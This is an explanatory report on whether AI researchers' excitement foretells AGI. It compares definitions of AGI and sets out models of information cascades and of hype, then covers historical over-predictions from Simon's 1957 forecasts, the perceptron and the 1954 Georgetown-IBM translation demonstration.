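# Can researchers' excitement foretell AGI? How to tell real breakthroughs from claimed ones

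## What is being predicted, and what would count as a sign of it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, in an article on military technology, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel spread it among computer scientists from 2001. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which started the field, already hoped for machines with human-level intelligence, and in several periods since then researchers have believed they were close. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its model Astra.

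This report asks two questions. The first is whether capability excitement foretells AGI. Capability excitement means a rise across a research community in the stated belief that AI is advancing fast and AGI is near. The second is whether a given advance is as large as its makers claim. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, which was a real advance in chess, but the machine could do nothing else. A research community could also be right that AGI is close even if the result everyone is discussing turns out to rest on a leaked test. Researchers' past record helps answer the first question, but it can't show whether a particular test score is sound.

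Both questions need a definition of AGI first, and there are several.

### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition uses paid work as the standard, but does not specify which work or how much of it counts as "most".

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) gives the strict definition, in which unaided machines accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey used the same name for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Both definitions appear in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted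 mostly by language models and checked by researchers. The strict definition is much more demanding than the older survey's, and HLMI always has the strict meaning here.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) rate systems on performance (how well they do a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they do that well). An "Emerging" system matches or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The percentiles cover only people who have the skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. The researchers rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI, which no public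 system had then reached, best fits what most earlier writers meant by AGI.

Morris and colleagues also object to OpenAI's use of economic value as the measure. They argue that some abilities that are part of intelligence have no clear market price, and that a system produces economic value only once someone uses it, so one kept in the laboratory by law or caution might never count. They want the definition to depend on what a system could do. Their own grid is coarse, with only two columns for generality, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made that criticism in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality, according to the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

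In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score models on ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability is worth ten points out of a hundred. The ten include mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, visual processing, speed and the storage of new long-term memories. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent.

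An imagined system shows how far these definitions diverge. In the essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a successor to OpenAI's model o3 that always finds the right web page and can download and run any program it needs. It can beat everyone at chess by downloading a chess engine, but it cannot learn a new skill from experience until its developers retrain it. They expect such a system to fail badly at many real tasks. Suppose, more generously, that it works without supervision and beats people at 60 percent of paid work by value.

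| Definition | Threshold | The imagined system |
|---|---|---|
| Charter of OpenAI | Outperforms people at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | Passes |
| HLMI, strict wording | Every task, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers | Fails on any task that takes months of learning on the job |
| Competent AGI, from Morris and colleagues | At least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | In doubt: they call learning new tasks a key prerequisite, but leave open whether any one task is compulsory |
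| Score of Hendrycks and colleagues | 100 percent across ten abilities | Fails: with nothing for long-term memory storage it can reach 90 percent at most |

The machine is the same in every row. Aguilera Briones ran a similar exercise, using evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim was supported only under a definition based on performance at chosen tasks. It was not supported under the DeepMind levels or the ten-ability score, and it could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that the systems could replace workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the details deserve some caution. Regardless of the scoring, when AGI is defined by performance at chosen tasks, the person who makes the claim usually chooses the tasks.

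### Capability, deployment and social effect

Even two people who share a definition of AGI may have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a system with the required capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use that capability in widespread products, and when productivity, labour markets or the balance of power between states measurably change. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

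The gaps can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster than electrical wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, but signing up does not mean that firms have changed how they work. Narayanan, in his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the steps with programming: language models are the invention, an AI code editor is a product built on it, and people who make simple apps for themselves are its early adopters. He stresses the distance between models and products because evaluating a model does not show whether a product is useful. Sarma and colleagues add that history may mislead here because a sufficiently capable system might help speed up its own deployment.

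"AGI by 2030" leaves at least two things unspecified, the definition of AGI and the stage. Wording alone can move an expert forecast by decades. In one large survey, the median answer shifted by 69 years when the question changed from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to the full automation of labour.

### Jaggedness

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and observers expect the same of machines. This expectation misleads them because AI systems are jagged, meaning that they are far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 points out of 10 for visual processing and, like GPT-4, none for storing long-term memories. Of the 30 points that separate the two models, none came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. A total score can therefore double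 without improvement in some of its parts. Both models are now a year or more old, so these scores are weak evidence about today's best systems.

"Nearly there" is hard to interpret because a score of 90 percent could belong to a system that falls a little short everywhere, or to one that is perfect at nine abilities and lacks the tenth entirely. Another round of ordinary improvement might fix the small shortfalls. The missing ability might need an idea that nobody has had yet, or it might be achieved next month, and nobody can tell which from the total. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own measure. They note that a system at 90 percent that scored zero on memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of abilities alongside the score.

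Workarounds also make it harder to judge what a system can do. A model with a large context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, can hold an entire codebase in view and so appear to have learned it. A search tool can make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and argued in 2025 that long contexts would not be enough for work that needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. They want to know whether the system has the underlying ability, since a workaround may fail when the task gets longer or less familiar. Morris and colleagues hold instead that only results matter, so a system that wins at chess by using a chess engine is good at chess. A practical test for an outside observer is whether the workaround still holds on tasks its designers did not have in mind.

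Jaggedness can also make observers too relaxed, because a system can matter without being good at everything. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are sceptical about AGI as a concept, expect AI to have transformative effects long before it is humanlike in every respect.

### Hits, false alarms and early signs

An indicator is something observable that is more likely if AGI is near than if it is not. We can judge an indicator by its hit rate, which is how often it appears when AGI is near, and its false alarm rate, which is how often it appears when AGI is not near.

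If a smoke detector sounds in 19 out of 20 fires, its hit rate is 95 percent. If it also sounds on 2 of every 100 evenings without a fire, its false alarm rate is 2 percent. The false alarm rate is different from the share of alarms that are false. In a house that never has a fire, every alarm is false, but the false alarm rate is still 2 percent. Both rates are needed to judge a detector, because one that rings constantly will never miss a fire and one with a dead battery will never give a false alarm.

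Researchers' excitement is harder to evaluate than a smoke detector. An engineer can test a detector by lighting a hundred fires, but there has not been even one agreed arrival of AGI to check excitement against. We can estimate excitement's false alarm rate from past periods when AGI was certainly not near. To estimate its hit rate, we have to use substitutes, such as whether researchers grew excited before other large advances. We also have to define "near", say as within five years, and for the most recent years nobody can yet tell whether the excitement was a hit or a false alarm.

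A sign is useful as a warning only if it comes early enough to act on, even though later evidence can be far more reliable. Whether a sign is early or late depends on the event being predicted. A sound test of a new system confirms that a capability exists, but it is also an early sign of deployment and social effects. Unemployment figures can only confirm a social effect. Sarma and colleagues would treat several signs as a reason to reconsider long timelines, including AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own and AI systems that automate more than half of AI research. Both would come well before any change in national statistics. Excitement can also be early or late. Researchers who are excited because they have used an unreleased system are reacting to something that already exists, but their excitement still gives outsiders advance notice. Excitement based on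 the same headlines everyone else has read adds no new information.

### The objection that AGI is no threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor think the search for such signs starts from a mistake. They argue that AGI, unlike the atomic bomb, has neither a moment of arrival that nobody could miss nor immediate effects. Definitions by impact, such as OpenAI's, describe the state of the world rather than a machine. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. Definitions by inner workings are hard to apply because nobody can observe those workings well. Definitions by test performance lead developers to build systems that beat the tests. People could therefore recognise AGI only in retrospect, and a company's announcement of it would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

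Specialists disagree about the same systems, which lends this some support. Musser spoke to Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because they were general, even if clumsy. Joscha Bach, an early member of the AGI community, thinks a system that must read the whole internet to learn does not yet count as general. More test results probably wouldn't settle their disagreement.

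A definition that requires every task withstands the objection better than the others do. HLMI is reached when no task is left that people do better or more cheaply. Uneven abilities do not make this threshold unclear, because a system that is far ahead in mathematics still falls short if there is one ordinary task it cannot do. Morris and colleagues similarly note that a tester can show that a system is not AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. The date when a system reached HLMI might become clear only later, as when economists date the start of a recession months after it began, but there would be a date, and a forecast of it would be right or wrong.

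This definition is coherent but hard to apply, because nobody can list every task. Morris and colleagues expect any workable pass mark to be somewhat below 100 percent, since individual people are not consistent across all tasks either. AI may also change most jobs years before it can do the last task. On that practical point, Narayanan and Kapoor seem to be right that nothing need happen when AI crosses a well-defined threshold. Decision-makers may do better to watch for a narrower event. A security agency has to follow particular capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, which may become dangerous before AGI arrives under any definition, while an education ministry can wait for changes in the labour market.

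## How researchers come to expect AGI soon

Agencies and ministries that watch for AI breakthroughs rely heavily on what researchers tell them, so it helps to know how researchers form their expectations. Suppose a company's unreleased model, working overnight without help, solves a research problem that one of its employees had worked on for three weeks. Five people see the result the next morning. A year later, the chief executive is telling investors that AGI is two years away, and people at rival companies are saying much the same. At some point during that year, most of what people were passing on stopped being new information.

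### From a demonstration to a public promise

The demonstration itself adds the most information, because five people now know that the model can solve this problem, which nobody knew the day before. They may still misjudge what it means, since the solution might have been in the training data, or the model might have failed on forty similar problems that nobody mentions.

Researchers' surprise adds a little more evidence, because it shows that the result beat the expectations of people who know the field. But a researcher who had underrated the previous model will be surprised by an ordinary improvement.

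For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Several of them extrapolated from the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had published a rising trend in time horizons. A scientist at an AI company said that if the trend was real "you can put it on a calendar", and guessed that a horizon of 40 hours was about five doublings away. Five doublings is a factor of 32, so his guess implies a starting horizon of about an hour and a quarter. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR estimated in early 2025, it will reach 40 hours in just under three years. If it doubles every four months, it will take 20 months.

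This arithmetic assumes that the trend will continue, and usually also that a system with a 40-hour horizon could do the work of a researcher. It adds no new observation. Past measurements provide some support for the first assumption, but much less evidence about whether long software tasks resemble research.

Talk among colleagues can add information or merely spread it. A colleague adds information if she has seen a similar result on another project, or knows why the overnight problem was easier than it looked. If she has only heard the same story, she adds nothing, although one more person is now repeating it. A new employee may hear the story from three people without learning that all three were at the same meeting.

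Money and recruits come next. An investor who tries the model on problems of her own choosing learns something about it, and others can learn a little from her decision to invest. Investors who follow her because of her reputation learn nothing more about the model themselves, but their money makes further progress more likely by paying for chips and staff.

The public promise mostly repeats earlier claims, often without conditions such as "if the trend holds". An outsider who hears it from the chief executive, two employees, an investor and a journalist may think that five sources independently agree, when all five are describing the same result.

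### How promises become duties

Sociologists have studied the later part of this sequence in other technologies, in a field called the sociology of expectations (see the editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*). The field's central idea comes from Van Lente (1993), who argued in *Promising technology* that promises turn into requirements. A researcher says that a technology could do something valuable, and a funder pays for the attempt. The researcher is now obliged to deliver what was only a possibility before. Rival companies and governments see the money and decide they need a programme too. When the early results fall short, the researcher has staff to pay and a reputation to protect, and a new promise is often the easiest way to get the next grant.

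Van Lente saw this happen when he and Arie Rip studied membrane technology, the filtering of liquids and gases through thin sheets. The engineers he met at conferences wanted to know what Shell was planning and what Japan was funding, and they talked about trains they must not miss. Each company took the others' activity as proof that the field had a future, and its own activity then helped convince them. One person told van Lente that membranes must be important because someone from a university was writing their history.

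Van Lente also found that specific promises rest on broader ones. Advocates of a new material appealed to the promise of membranes in general, which in turn relied on a belief that technology always advances. A funder who already holds that belief only has to decide which technology to back. Society leaves much of that choice to engineers, and blames them if the country falls behind.

Developers of a technology most need to make promises before they have a product to sell. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, point out that investment must continue through the years before anyone has shown that a technology is useful. AI companies have products and revenue, but the scale of their spending still depends on belief about the future. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year, and that managing investors'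 expectations is central to raising it.

All this explains why people might keep making promises whether or not the technology improves, but it doesn't show that any given promise is false. One long case study, *Biomass boom or bubble* (2016), supports only part of the theory. It followed a method of turning plant matter into gas for energy from the late 1970s through two cycles of hype and disappointment. Expectations changed mainly with the surrounding circumstances and less with technical progress, as a sceptic about excitement would predict. But earlier expectations had little influence on later ones, so promises did not simply lead to more promises. With AI, a rise in excitement that follows a new result therefore deserves more attention than one that follows a rival's funding round.

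### How a group can copy itself into error

A group can reach a wrong conclusion even if nobody in it exaggerates. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described information cascades, in which people sensibly copy those who spoke before them and so stop revealing their own knowledge. A cascade can happen only if people speak in turn and hear one another's conclusions but not the evidence behind them.

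Suppose AGI is either near or not near, and researchers start out thinking the two equally likely. Each has one piece of private evidence, which points to the right answer 60 percent of the time. Ada speaks first and says what her evidence suggests. Ben speaks after hearing her. If his evidence agrees with hers, he says the same. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel out, and in this version of the model an undecided person follows their own evidence. Either way, Ben says what his own evidence suggests, so listeners can work out what it was.

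Ada and Ben are both right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and both wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They disagree in the remaining 48% of cases.

Carla speaks next. If Ada and Ben agree, she copies them even if her own evidence points the other way, because they have two pieces of evidence and she has one. Dev therefore learns nothing about her evidence from what she says. He is in the same position she was, so he copies too, and so does everyone after him. If Ada and Ben disagree, their evidence cancels out and Carla relies on her own, as Ada did.

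Agreement comes quickly. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten speakers is 0.48 to the fifth power, or under 3 percent. The group settles on the right answer in 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 percent, of cases and on the wrong one in about 31 percent. Almost none of the speakers report their own evidence. If 101 researchers had instead written theirs down and counted it, the majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

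Agreement among researchers is weaker evidence when they share sources. Suppose ten researchers all say that AGI is near. If each relies on separate evidence that is right 60 percent of the time, an observer who began at even odds should be about 98 percent sure that they are right. If eight of them copied the other two, the figure is 69 percent. If all ten read the same chart, it is 60 percent. An observer who hears only their conclusions can't tell these cases apart. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors are likely to be correlated.

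Real researchers show one another results and argue about them instead of announcing verdicts in turn, and some have much better evidence than others. A single good test can break a cascade. If a researcher's evidence is right 80 percent of the time, it favours her conclusion by 4 to 1. Agreement between Ada and Ben favours theirs by only 9 to 4, so she will speak against them if her evidence contradicts theirs. The model therefore describes investors, journalists and researchers in neighbouring fields better than it describes the team that ran the experiment. Copying can also keep excitement down. In a well-known experiment, people in a room filling with smoke were slower to report it when those around them stayed calm.

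### What researchers say shapes their views

Field and colleagues interviewed researchers about AI systems that can do AI research, rather than about AGI itself. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They found seven through a search of published papers on AI-assisted research and intelligence explosions (runaway cycles in which AI builds better AI), eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and the network of a training programme in AI alignment. Of the 25, seven worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, four had left such companies, nine were at universities, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Field alone identified the themes in the transcripts, and the AI model Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts.

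The sample is small, and most of the people in it were already interested in the subject, so its percentages don't represent the profession as a whole. The reasons people gave are more useful.

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics were more divided. Several saw major obstacles that would need new ideas, but one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. The four former company researchers were also divided.

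Company researchers attributed their views to their own experience. One said that people inside had watched the systems improve for years and seen arguments against further improvement proved false. They added that their leaders raised the subject and encouraged staff to discuss it. The academics described a culture of doubt, shaped by decades of broken promises and a peer review system that rewards criticism. A professor said that in academia "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough." A PhD student said that anyone who brought up an intelligence explosion risked looking like a crackpot. The few participants who knew the Chinese and European research communities reported more scepticism there than in Silicon Valley.

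The academics' doubt needs explaining as much as the companies' belief, because both groups work among people who reward the local opinion. In the companies, experience, colleagues, management and money all push researchers towards expecting AGI soon, while at universities most of the pressures push the other way. Their disagreement therefore can't show which group is right.

Selection widens the gap in belief between the companies and the field as a whole. Participants from the companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers believe AGI is near, and that a fifth of the believers join a company but only a twentieth of the others do. The companies then employ 60 believers and 35 others. About 63 percent of their researchers believe AGI is near, compared with 30 percent of the whole field, although nobody has learned anything or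 changed their mind. A visitor who interviewed only company researchers would greatly overestimate how convinced the field is.

Selection does not make the believers wrong, since some may have joined because they understood the evidence early. It also cannot explain why people who were already there change their minds. If researchers who arrived as doubters come to believe after a year with the unreleased models, the cause must be the evidence, the people around them or the pressures of the job. Testing this would require interviewing the same people before and after they join, and Field and colleagues interviewed each person only once.

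### The certainty trough

Studies of older technologies give a reason to expect the opposite pattern, with more doubt among insiders. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, concluded that the people closest to a technology do not necessarily have the most confidence in it. His best-known case is the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The people who produced the accuracy figures knew how much guesswork went into them. People who were committed to the missile programme and used the figures without producing them had the fewest doubts, while opponents of the programme had the most. Barry Goldwater, a 1964 presidential candidate who favoured bombers, made the missiles' unproven accuracy a campaign issue. The title refers to the dip in uncertainty among committed users when uncertainty is plotted against distance from the technology.

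In AI, this would mean that investors, executives and corporate customers are the most confident, and that the people who train and test the models have more doubts. The interviews by Field and colleagues can hardly test this, because almost nobody in the sample except the startup founder was a committed user. The company researchers were more confident than the academics, but this doesn't contradict the prediction, because those two groups are at opposite ends of MacKenzie's curve and the committed users are in the trough between them.

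The answer also depends on what people are uncertain about. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that AI developers commonly admit they can't always explain or predict what their systems do, which is the kind of doubt MacKenzie found among insiders. The same developers may still be quite sure that next year's model will be better, because they have watched models improve year after year and can know how fast that is happening without understanding how the models work.

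AI researchers are also hard to sort into producers and users. They build a model and then spend the day writing code with it, so they have a producer's knowledge and may also have a user's attachment. Lahsen had similar trouble telling the two groups apart when she observed and interviewed people who build large computer models of the climate and the atmospheric scientists who work with them. She found that the builders were sometimes worse than some users at spotting a model's shortcomings. The trough probably describes part of what happens in AI laboratories, but it doesn't justify assuming that whoever is closest to a system judges it best. It may be worth asking people whose job is to make the system fail before asking those who are proud of it.

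### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

An expectation can also change the outcome. Moore's Law holds that the number of components on the most advanced chips doubles at a steady pace, originally about once a year. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, argues that such patterns last partly because engineers believe they will.

His example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers broadly agreed that speeds would rise about tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie that he therefore set out to make it ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert told the designer to expect chips about four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by running several processors together. Designers also aimed no higher than the forecast, because a more ambitious target would have brought more risk and cost, and few customers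 paid more than $20 million for a machine.

Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace with the law, and the American semiconductor industry built its planning documents around it. Sarma and colleagues think AGI forecasts can work similarly. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment. A forecast that frightens governments into regulating could also change the outcome it predicts.

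Excitement is harder to interpret as a sign of AGI if it also attracts the money that builds AGI. An observer who took that excitement seriously would have been right to, even though nobody had foreseen AGI. But the same excitement would attract the same money if AGI were out of reach. The designer of the ETA10 knew where each part of his tenfold gain would come from. Researchers who expect AGI soon have a path like that only if present methods are enough to reach AGI, and they disagree about that.

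### What insiders know before everyone else

Copying, selection and the need for money can all produce excitement without evidence, but excited insiders may still have evidence. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and working on its safety before releasing it, so its staff knew things about AI that outsiders could only guess at. An outsider who dismissed their excitement as hype during those months would have been ignoring the best-informed people.

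The advantage may grow. Field and colleagues got clear views from 20 people on whether companies would release models that can do AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models for their own use, four expected them to release the models, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government. Those who expected secrecy pointed out that a release helps competitors and that computing power used to serve customers is not available for research. Those who expected release mostly pointed to the need for revenue. If companies do keep these models private, what insiders let slip may be the only early evidence that outsiders get. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that the best data on how much AI contributes to AI research, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belongs to the companies.

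The model of cascades also helps the insiders' case. Cascades go wrong because nobody adds evidence after the first speakers, but a laboratory produces new evidence every week. Rival companies also hide results from one another. If staff at three of them become excited in the same month because of three separate unpublished results, their excitement is much stronger evidence than that of three people who have read the same paper. Outsiders can't easily tell how separate the results are, since staff change jobs, rumours travel and researchers at different companies are often friends.

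But access doesn't settle when AGI will come. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Daily use of a system is also a poor measure of its value. METR found that experienced programmers who believed AI had made them faster were slower with it. Sceptics in the interviews noted that companies which answer to investors have a reason to exaggerate.

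Insiders learn what the next system can do some months before the public does. They extrapolate about later systems like everyone else, with better data but the same assumptions. Their reports therefore deserve most weight when they describe something an unreleased model has already done, in enough detail for outsiders to check later. If an employee says in March that a model can run a week-long experiment unaided, and the company releases it in September, outside users can test that claim. The release would provide little evidence about the same employee's prediction that AGI is three years away.

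## When excitement ran ahead of capability

In most of the best-known cases of AI hype, someone had built a machine that worked. People went wrong when they used its results to predict what its successors would soon do. To find the error in each case, it helps to ask what people claimed, what they had shown, which test available at the time would have revealed the gap, and what happened next.

### The ten-year predictions of 1957

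In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers, who apply mathematics to running organisations, that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs by then. Simon wrote the talk with Allen Newell, another AI pioneer, and Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints much of it. Simon went on to predict that machines would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind in "a visible future", though Open Philanthropy (2016) notes that he gave no explicit date.

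He could point to working programs. One, which he developed with Newell and J. C. Shaw, used heuristics, rules of thumb that cut down the search, to find proofs of mathematical theorems. Other people's programs distinguished the letter O from the letter A, designed small electric motors, played decent checkers and composed music in the style of Palestrina. He could say only that several computers could play chess at a rudimentary level. He also warned his audience that there were still very few successful heuristic programs.

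A few games against ordinary club players would have shown how far computers were from winning the chess title. The program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote about two years later took more than an hour over each move, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. *A Jangling Noise of Words* (Eisenberg, 1966), published less than two years before Simon's deadline, listed "mediocre chess" among the things computers could do. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years after the deadline, although the title was not at stake.

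When a professor asked Simon for the source of his chess prediction, Simon called the set of predictions it belonged to "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He was right that computers could reach the top in chess, which many people doubted, but his date was three decades too early.

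In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) reports that other researchers told the magazine's reporter that "an era dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines" was close. The obvious test was to give a computer an ordinary clerk's job for a day. Eisenberg remarked that no existing computer could read an aunt's bad handwriting, and that none could combine even the few skills that computers had separately. When the twenty years ended in 1985, people still did most office work.

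A later chess forecast did much better. In 1995 Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would beat the world champion in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats this as an exception among AI forecasts, most of which have done badly, and suggests that it worked because chess has an accepted measure of skill. The forecast was also easier because Russell and Norvig had thirty years of ratings and needed to look only two years ahead. Simon had no such series, and nobody has one for general intelligence.

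### The perceptron

In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research's *Digital Computer Newsletter* announced a machine that could recognise its surroundings "without any human training or control". Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, had designed it with navy money and named it the perceptron. The newsletter predicted that it would sort what it saw into classes such as squares, clouds, trees and people, with a success rate that could become virtually perfect. The *New York Times* went further, telling readers that the navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. A few days later the paper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", which is reproduced in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*.

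The machine itself, with its 400 light sensors, was still about a year from being finished. Rosenblatt's team had simulated it on an ordinary IBM computer. Reporters saw the simulation learn, after about fifty tries, to tell cards marked on the left from those marked on the right.

Researchers could have used pencil and paper to find one limit of the simplest kind of perceptron. Its output unit multiplies the signal from each sensor by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changes the weights. Suppose the unit should switch on only when exactly one of two lamps is lit. When both are dark, the total is zero and the unit must stay off, so the threshold can't be below zero. When one lamp is lit, the unit must switch on, so each lamp's weight must exceed the threshold. The two weights together must then exceed it too, so the unit also switches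 on when both lamps are lit, and no training can prevent this.

Rosenblatt's design had a layer of randomly wired units between the sensors and the output, which can handle this small case. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT showed that harder cases remain. To tell whether a figure is in one piece, for instance, a perceptron needs intermediate units that each cover more of the picture as the picture grows. An experimenter in 1958 could have found problems sooner by testing the simulation on photographs of trees and people instead of marked cards.

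Funding for research on such networks became scarce around 1970. In the 1980s researchers learned how to train networks with several layers, and in 2012 one of these clearly beat other methods at naming objects in everyday photographs. Rosenblatt's basic idea was good, but his sponsors announced the result about half a century early.

### Machine translation

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences, and a computer printed them in English. The linguist Léon Dostert of Georgetown University, who ran the project with IBM, told reporters that machine translation in important fields might be a fact in "five, perhaps three, years". Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, thinks the demonstration probably brought machine translation the most widespread publicity it ever received.

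The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 word stems and endings. Each entry carried numerical codes, which the rules used to choose between two English words or to swap the order of neighbouring ones. For example, the stem *ugl-* could mean "angle" or "coal". The program used the code on the ending to make this real translation decision correctly, printing "angle" if the ending was *-a* and "coal" if it was *-ya*.

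The Georgetown-IBM system, demonstrated in 1954, translated sixty or so Russian sentences into English and could handle few others. None of the sentences was negative, a question or a compound sentence, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person. Most were about chemistry and followed a handful of patterns, but journalists preferred the twenty or so on other subjects, such as one about how people transmit thoughts by speech. Hutchins found that the team had written dictionary entries and codes specifically to make the sentences work. Anyone at the demonstration could have exposed this by asking the system to translate a paragraph from a Russian journal, chosen after the dictionary was finished. Other translation researchers were dismissive at the time, partly because they objected to research conducted through newspapers.

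Dostert also wanted to attract money, and he succeeded. In 1956 Georgetown received a large grant from the CIA by way of the National Science Foundation. His new team examined the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

In 1964 the agencies funding machine translation research appointed a committee, ALPAC, to review it. ALPAC (1966) reported that no machine had yet translated general scientific text without human editing, and that none was about to. After eight years of work at Georgetown, people still had to correct the machine's output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In a test the committee cited, readers were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower with unedited machine translations of physics text than with human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. ALPAC printed recent machine translations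 beside machine-translated sentences from 1954 and observed that the older ones were easier to read. The members wrote that early results on simple or selected text had been "deceptively encouraging".

Hutchins thinks this comparison was unfair, because the 1954 program was a showcase and the later ones attempted the real task. That is a fair defence of the later researchers, and it is also why nobody should have based a forecast on the showcase.

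The committee did find a computer aid that helped translators. The West German armed forces used a computer to print a glossary of the technical terms in each document, in the order they appeared. Translators who used the glossary made a third fewer errors, and those without it needed 66 percent more time on average.

Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that "the bloom is now off the rose". Hutchins (1996) reports in *ALPAC* that substantial American funding for machine translation stopped for some twenty years, and that for a long time people in the field were almost ashamed to mention an interest in it. Prószéky recounts in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report* that the field revived in the 1990s, more than thirty years after Dostert's dates, when researchers could use large collections of text.

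### A robot in *Life* magazine, and the Lighthill report

Marvin Minsky supposedly told a reporter in 1970 that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months it would teach itself to genius level. The quotation comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in *Life*. Many of the other researchers Darrach questioned thought the timetable somewhat wishful and commonly asked for 15 years, but he reports that all of them agreed such a machine would come.

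Minsky may not have said it. Darrach was writing for effect and gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald. The AI historian Daniel Crevier reports that Minsky believed Darrach had misquoted him. Minsky was far more guarded elsewhere. He said, "We do not like to predict how far artificial intelligence can be carried", in MIT Technology Review's *The tricky challenge of making machines that see*. He expects machines very similar to us "in less than five centuries" in Asia Times' *The NSA does the 1980s* (2014). The colleagues' estimate of 15 years may therefore be better evidence of what the field believed, although it also depends on Darrach's reporting.

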